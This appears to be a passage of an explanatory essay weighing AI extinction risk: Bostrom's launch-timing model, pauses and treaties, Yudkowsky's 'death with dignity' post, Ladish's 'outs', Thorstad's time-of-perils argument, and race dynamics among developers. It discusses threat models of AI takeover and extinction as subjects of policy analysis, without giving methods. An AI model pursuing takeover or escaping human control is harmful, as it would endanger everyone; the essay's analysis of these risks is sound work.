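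Even a weak wish of this kind greatly changes the answer. Another reader suggested assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 5 percent a year, people who care only about their own lifespans should launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32 percent. Giving up a tenth of their life expectancy would let them wait until about year 22, when the risk of extinction would be half that, at 16 percent. Their personal loss would be fairly small because life expectancy falls only slowly as the launch moves past the date that maximizes it.

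Several readers also worried that the launch could go wrong in ways worse than death. For example, a few powerful people might use obedient machines to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Under a calculation that counts only years of life, a thousand years of this would be a great success. Giving such years a negative quality would lower the acceptable risk, but would require estimating how likely they are, which may be even harder than estimating the risk of extinction.

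### Wealth instead of long life

The economist Charles Jones studied a different reward, faster economic growth, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, as Bostrom describes it, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best duration depends very strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. People will tolerate much more total risk if the AI also makes them less likely to die of other causes.

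A simpler example, not from Jones, shows why. Suppose a single gamble either kills everyone or makes each person ten times richer, and people now value a year of life at four times their annual spending. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for three levels of relative risk aversion, the measure used in the saving model.

| Relative risk aversion | Ten times richer | A thousand times richer | Ten times richer, and remaining life doubles |
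|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 63% | 68% |
| 2 | 18% | 20% | 59% |
| 3 | 11% | 11% | 56% |

With a risk aversion of 3, being a thousand times richer is hardly better than being ten times richer, so no amount of wealth would justify a risk much above 11 percent. Doubling people's remaining years raises the limit to 56 percent because, in this example, the extra years are as valuable as the ones they already expect. People who are already comfortable should therefore be much more cautious about an AI that only makes them rich than about one that also cures their diseases.

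Companies and governments often justify fast AI progress by pointing to economic growth. If growth is the main benefit, a society with the higher level of risk aversion should refuse risks that are easily acceptable in Bostrom's model. The hope of medical progress strengthens the case for taking risks, but only if safer systems couldn't provide most of that progress.

Jones has also studied how much people should spend to reduce the danger. A rough answer follows from the $10 million value of a life used in the calculation about driving. At that value, lowering everyone's risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000 per person, roughly the annual output per person in the United States. Spending 1 percent of a year's output on safety would therefore be worth the money if it lowered the risk by about one hundredth of a percentage point. This calculation ignores future generations,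 so a person doesn't have to care about the distant future to think that safety research deserves a lot more money.

### Slowing down, stopping or going ahead

By the autumn of 2026, whether to slow AI development had become a practical question. Dario Amodei had described the dangers of AI at length in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but Häggström criticized him for insisting that developers keep advancing AI capabilities and for ending the essay with the words "We have no time to lose". Häggström worried that Bostrom's paper would encourage Amodei to go even faster. In September, however, Amodei called for slower progress to give alignment work an extra year or two.

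Whether that would be worth the delay depends on how much the risk falls and on what people care about. For a current extinction risk of 10 percent, the table gives the smallest reduction that would justify waiting one more year under three assumptions.

| What counts | Cost of a year's delay | Necessary fall in a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people now alive, using Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% of people die | 2.2 points |
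| The same, using the actual death rate | 0.8% of people die | 0.6 points |
| Humanity's survival alone, with other dangers of 2% a century | 0.02% chance of extinction from another cause | 0.02 points |

The last row assumes that a successful superintelligence would remove the other dangers. If it wouldn't, waiting would do no harm by that standard. The necessary reduction is about a hundred times larger in the first row than in the last, so people who agree about the risk can still disagree about whether to delay.

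Amodei's proposal passes all three tests if the extra time would reduce the risk as much as he believes. Two years of delay would have to cut a 10 percent risk to about 5.5 percent using Bostrom's death rate, or to about 8.7 percent using the actual death rate. Halving the risk would be enough in either case. The twelve weeks that Häggström calculated from Anthropic's fourteen-day waits would need to lower the risk by only half a percentage point using Bostrom's death rate, but researchers may not be able to achieve even that in such short interruptions.

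Bostrom and Amodei would probably disagree about when to slow AI development. Bostrom thinks a pause is most useful once AGI is available, while Amodei wants slower progress before machines take over the work of improving themselves. Bostrom's plan would give researchers a better system to study, but Amodei's would leave more room for error if people don't recognize the dangerous moment until it has passed.

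People who oppose any slowdown because of the lives lost to delay need another argument unless they think the risk is very low. If the risk is 1 percent, a full year's delay is never worthwhile at Bostrom's death rate, because even removing the risk entirely wouldn't make up for the deaths during that year. At 10 percent, opponents have to argue that the extra time would hardly help or that trying to slow down would make things worse.

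Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programs. Better chips and algorithms might accumulate in the meantime and make progress more sudden when the pause ended. An early pause that seemed pointless might make people unwilling to accept a later one they needed. One reader dismissed most of this list as straw men. Several of the dangers seem real, but listing them doesn't show how likely they are.

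Suppose that a one-year pause would lower the risk from 10 to 6 percent if it worked, and raise it to 15 percent if it backfired. With Bostrom's death rate, the pause is worthwhile if the chance of backfiring is below about 20 percent. With the actual death rate, that threshold rises to about 37 percent. How governments and companies carry out a pause may therefore matter as much as its length.

Bostrom is least worried about a pause in which a leading developer uses its head start to take extra precautions, because it ends when a competitor catches up. A government ban could last longer but might exempt the military. An international ban with good inspections could close that loophole, but it might become permanent or require a system of control that a future government could abuse. He sees more promise in limited agreements, such as one in which the United States and China suspend large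 training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest computing centres are idle.

The treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose would go further by preventing anyone from building superintelligence too early. Their comparison with the nuclear industry, which guards against much smaller risks, is incomplete because a nuclear power station doesn't offer anyone 1,400 years of life. But an accident at one couldn't end humanity either, and that difference may easily matter more to someone who counts future generations.

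Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban without a time limit, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Bostrom's own model would support a very long ban if it used their beliefs about the danger. With a starting risk of 99 percent, the best wait in the model is 35 years if safety research lowers the risk by 1 percent a year, 58 years if it lowers it by 0.1 percent, and forever if it makes no progress. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the risk is so high and falling so slowly, the model supports a very long ban without giving future generations any more weight than it already does.

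## How to act when survival is thought unlikely

Trying to improve humanity's chance of surviving a Singularity can be worthwhile even for someone who puts that chance at 1 percent, because the value of an action depends on how much it changes the odds. With eight billion people alive, raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 percent saves 80 million lives in expectation, as many as raising it from 50 to 51 percent. Raising it by even a millionth of a percentage point saves 80 lives in expectation.

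Pessimism could still be a reason to give up if bad odds are harder to improve than even ones.

### Death with dignity

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, so people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Despite the name, people could earn dignity only by working for survival, because he measured it in humanity's log odds of surviving.

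The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. A 1 percent chance means odds of 1 to 99. At 2 percent the odds are 2 to 98, slightly more than double. Going from 50 to about 67 percent improves the odds by the same factor, so it is an equal step in log odds. The step from 1 to 2 percent is nearly 18 times as big as the step from 50 to 51 percent.

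Yudkowsky chose this measure because he thinks the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as useful work accumulates. Near the bottom, a lot of progress barely changes the probability. In log odds the curve becomes a straight line, so equal progress adds the same amount at any point. He calls each doubling of the odds one bit of dignity. The table shows how many lives one doubling is worth.

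| Chance of survival before | Chance after the odds double | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8 million |
| 1% | 2.0% | 78 million |
| 10% | 18.2% | 655 million |
| 50% | 66.7% | 1.3 billion |
| 90% | 94.7% | 379 million |
| 99% | 99.5% | 40 million |

If the curve is right, the same work does 17 times as much good when the chance of survival is 50 percent as when it is 1 percent, so pessimists should expect less from their efforts. Yudkowsky applied this conclusion to himself, writing that he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when the chance seemed around 50 percent, and that he was now trying a little less hard. But by the same table, someone who puts the chance at 99 percent has even less reason to work on improving the odds than someone who puts it at 1 percent.

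Ten doublings of the odds would raise a 0.1 percent chance of survival past 50 percent, although the first five would raise it only to about 3 percent and would look almost useless at the time. Yudkowsky told his readers not to count on this.

Log odds of survival are useful for measuring progress, but maximizing them would be a mistake. A gamble with equal chances of raising the probability of survival from 1 percent to 10 percent or lowering it to 0.01 percent would make survival about five times as likely overall. It would also lower the average log odds, so someone maximizing them would refuse it.

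### Why bad odds don't excuse desperate measures

A person who expects everyone to die may feel free to lie, break rules or risk everything on a plan that will probably fail. Yudkowsky spent much of the post arguing against this. He thinks alignment leaves so little room for error that a clever scheme which seems to have a 40 percent chance of working has almost none, and that schemes people adopt in desperation usually do harm. Even a 1 percent chance of survival can get worse. If a reckless plan has one chance in ten of tripling it and otherwise halves it, the average chance falls to 0.75 percent, which means 20 million fewer expected survivors.

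Yudkowsky also thinks people count consequences too narrowly when they consider breaking rules. Robbing a bank to help the poor looks good only to someone who forgets what would happen if others copied the idea. Lying about how much hope there is might calm people or attract money, but then nobody could trust the liars if an unexpected chance of survival appeared and people had to act together. He also sees no reason to give up his ethics for a plan that will fail anyway, though this argument applies only to people who agree that the plan will fail. When asked about admirers who seemed less safe to be around than he was, he said he had failed to teach them what he knew.

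The post ends with the question of whether it is an April Fool's joke, followed by an evasive answer. A colleague at MIRI later explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that only the title and that answer were jokes, and added that MIRI's researchers were not all equally gloomy. In a survey a year earlier, five of them had put the risk at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. On Yudkowsky's curve, doubling the odds of survival raises its probability about eight times as much at a 70 percent risk as at 98 percent, so these colleagues could reasonably disagree about how hard to push themselves.

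Readers argued mostly about the tone. One rejected the slogan with an expletive, because aiming for dignity felt like giving up and wouldn't make anyone fight as hard as aiming for a wonderful future. Another was relieved not to have to pretend that some plan was going to work. A third said the post had brought them to tears and asked for help coping with the idea of doom. One of Yudkowsky's co-workers thought that Yudkowsky's framing helps people avoid deceiving themselves, while the more defiant one helps them stay motivated, and advised people to use whichever works for them. The comments don't show which reaction was typical, since people with strong feelings were the most likely to comment.

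### Planning for the worlds in which effort matters

Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts Yudkowsky's strategy but finds its name depressing, because it makes people think of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. The alternative name comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly looks for "outs", the draws that could still win the game, and plays to be ready for one of them, because just limiting the damage would still mean losing.

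People choosing between two kinds of work can ignore every possible world in which neither would make a difference. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 percent chance that alignment is too hard to solve in time, a 9 percent chance that it is hard but solvable, and a 1 percent chance that one particular trick makes it easy. Neither general research nor work on the trick would help in the first case, so only the other two matter to the comparison. General research would add 2 percentage points to the chance of survival in both of them, and work on the trick would add 10 points, but only in the last. Overall, general research adds 0.2 points and work on the trick adds 0.1.

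It would be a mistake to go further and assume that the trick works, because that would make it look five times as good as general research when it is really half as good. Yudkowsky warns that people who start doing this go on to assume away each fact they meet that would doom them. After five such assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a 1-in-3,125 chance of being real.

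Ladish admits that talk of outs carries this risk, but distinguishes assuming that something will go right from working on it because it has to go right. If survival needs three independent things, each with a 20 percent chance, humanity has a 0.8 percent chance of surviving. Raising one of them to 40 percent doubles that, even though the other two will probably fail. A reader objected that in real life, unlike in a card game, we don't know what is in the deck. One of humanity's outs may be that the situation is less bad than it looks, and in that case ordinary sensible work is better than a plan designed for desperate circumstances. Mowshowitz's advice to keep saving and raising a family rests on the same possibility.

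### Why pessimism can make safety work worth less

So far the calculation has counted only people now alive. Many who work on extinction risk also count future generations, and the philosopher David Thorstad has shown that pessimism can weaken their case. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human life has the same value v and every century carries the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then

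v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 percent it is worth 999.

Now let people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing later risks. Humanity's chance of getting through the century rises by fr. If it does get through, it gains the value of this century plus the expected value of the future after it, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The cut is therefore worth

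fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out because a higher risk leaves more to prevent now but a shorter expected future afterwards. Halving a 20 percent risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and a surviving civilization can expect five centuries, so the reduction is worth half a century. Halving a 2 percent risk adds only one point, but a surviving civilization can then expect 50 centuries, so the reduction is again worth half a century.

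Pessimists gain less from reducing risk by a fixed number of percentage points, because the same danger returns in the next century. A one-point reduction is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20 percent and half a century when it is 2 percent. Raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 percent is worth only about half as much as raising it from 50 to 51 percent.

*High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, tests whether more generous assumptions strengthen the case for reducing risk. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much and so on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, is still worth only half as much as the first century. If every century is instead worth the same, but the risk is cut by a tenth in all of them, the gain is five ninths of one century's value.

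What does help is a danger that ends. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's. If the high risk r lasts for N centuries and then falls to a lower risk q, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f · r(1 − r)^(N−1) · v(1 − q)/q

The first part cannot exceed one century. The second part is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, which can be enormous. The table gives the total, in centuries, for a 20 percent risk and a cut of one tenth.

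| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same risk every day for a year. The first person has a 64 percent chance of surviving and should spend heavily on safety. The second has almost no chance of surviving, whatever they do, and would be wiser to enjoy the time they have.

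The danger from a Singularity might pass quickly. If it ends within this century, N is 1 and the formula simplifies to frv/q. The risk no longer cancels out, so a pessimist has more reason to act. If the later risk is 0.01 percent per century, cutting the danger by a tenth is worth 200 centuries when the danger is 20 percent and 900 when it is 90 percent. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 100 centuries, whether from 1 to 2 percent or from 50 to 51. But if the danger lasts two centuries, a proportional cut is worth most when the risk is about 50 percent per century, and less as the risk rises above that.

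### Whether the danger would end

People usually fear extinction because technology has become so destructive, and Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be even more destructive. He doubts that wisdom, wealth or settling other planets would reduce the risk enough. A united humanity would take extinction more seriously than separate nations do, but its stake would be only twenty times that of a country with 5 percent of the world's people, and only about six times that of India or China. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk nearly disappears. Thorstad replies that the model attributes the risk to consumption, when the main dangers come from new technology, and that each country would rather let others pay for safety. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes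 this century at 1 in 10,000, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6.

He leaves out AI, the most important case for anyone thinking about a Singularity. Some people expect AI to end the danger by putting one capable system in charge of civilization. A trustworthy superintelligence might keep humanity safe for a very long time, but Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne expect each more powerful system to bring the danger back.

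When Thorstad discussed *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected to the idea that risk stays constant after the danger has passed. At 0.01 percent a century, humanity would have practically no chance of lasting ten billion years. The reader expected the risk to keep falling, since a larger population is harder to wipe out and engineers routinely make machines thousands of times more reliable. Thorstad answered that in most models humanity can hope to last forever only if the risk keeps falling exponentially or faster. A slower fall can be enough. If the risk is 1 percent in the first century, a quarter of that in the second, a ninth in the third and so on, the risks add up to about 1.6 percent. But Thorstad is right that somebody needs to explain why the risk would fall.

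The same reader suggested that later centuries could be worth a billion times as much as ours, based on how much of the sun's energy people might use. Thorstad agreed that constant value is unrealistic, but his growth models assume a gradual rise, and a sudden jump overturns the result. If every century after this one were worth a billion times as much and still carried a 20 percent risk, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth as much as 80 million centuries like ours. A Singularity is one of the few events that could cause such a jump, although using a billion times as much energy might not make life nearly a billion times as good.

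Another reader argued that a risk that is high now and low later is no stranger than the alternatives. Humanity has survived too long for the risk to have always been high, so the question is whether it will stay high. The reader noted that people who survive a shooting or a serious infection usually return to near their normal risk, and that hardly anyone lives for long with a one-in-five chance of dying in each period. A third reader replied that the risk might also drift or rise and fall repeatedly, and the second admitted to overlooking that.

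Thorstad similarly argues that the form of the hypothesis matters, because a danger that disappears for good is very different from one that recurs. If one century in every ten carried a 20 percent risk and the others carried none, people who had just entered a safe period could expect about 50 more centuries, compared with about 10,000 at a steady risk of 0.01 percent per century.

A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another critique of Thorstad, complains that academic critics neglect uncertainty about which model is right. Someone who gives a 1 percent chance to the table's best case, worth 160 centuries, and otherwise expects constant risk should value the cut at 1.7 centuries instead of 0.1. At one chance in 100,000, though, the best case adds almost nothing. So the argument depends on how likely lasting safety is, and reasonable people could choose either probability.

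### What the belief does to people

Pessimism also affects what people do, regardless of the calculations. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes people who think nothing they do has a decent chance of saving humanity, and who therefore stay in bed depressed or spend a large technology salary on short-term pleasures. Such fatalism can be self-fulfilling. If humanity has a 30 percent chance when enough people try and 5 percent when nobody does, a forecast of 5 percent is right only if people believe it and stop trying. But one reader of Yudkowsky's post reported that thinking friends, family and any future children would die soon made preventing their deaths seem more worthwhile than a well-paid job.

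The Harvard event whose attendees gave such high estimates of the risk also provides some evidence of how warnings affect people. It was held in March 2026 and consisted of a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 attendees' answers to the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. The share who thought reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, a difference of only two or three people.

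Among attendees who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them, while among self-described experts, 20 percent lowered theirs and none raised them. Warnings may therefore have less effect as more people become familiar with the arguments.

The attendees still thought the problem deserved attention, so they hadn't become fatalistic in that sense. But agreeing that it should be a priority takes no effort, and the survey measured their beliefs, not their mood or later actions. The result also may not apply to people who would never attend such an event.

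Calling AI a priority also doesn't commit anyone to a particular law. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a study of American attitudes, treats support for soft and strong regulation separately, because people who want AI regulated may disagree about how strictly. It also measures how much people trust governments, companies and AI systems. A warning could frighten someone who trusts none of these without persuading them to give a government more power.

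Developers can use pessimism as an excuse for racing. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later. He meant that persuading the leading companies wouldn't be enough, but a company could use the same reasoning to justify going ahead. For example, a company might put the risk of extinction at 50 percent if a rival builds the first superintelligence and at 45 percent if the company builds it. If somebody is certain to build one, joining the race appears to save 400 million expected lives.

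That conclusion is easily overturned. Several companies may each believe they are the safest, and at most one of them is right. If the company's entry makes everyone hurry and raises the risk by more than five percentage points, it does more harm than good. Holding back might also help bring about a general halt. If the risk after a halt were 5 percent, the company should stay out as long as its restraint had more than one chance in nine of producing a halt. Companies that publicly call the race unstoppable reduce that chance, because they give their rivals less reason to think holding back would work.
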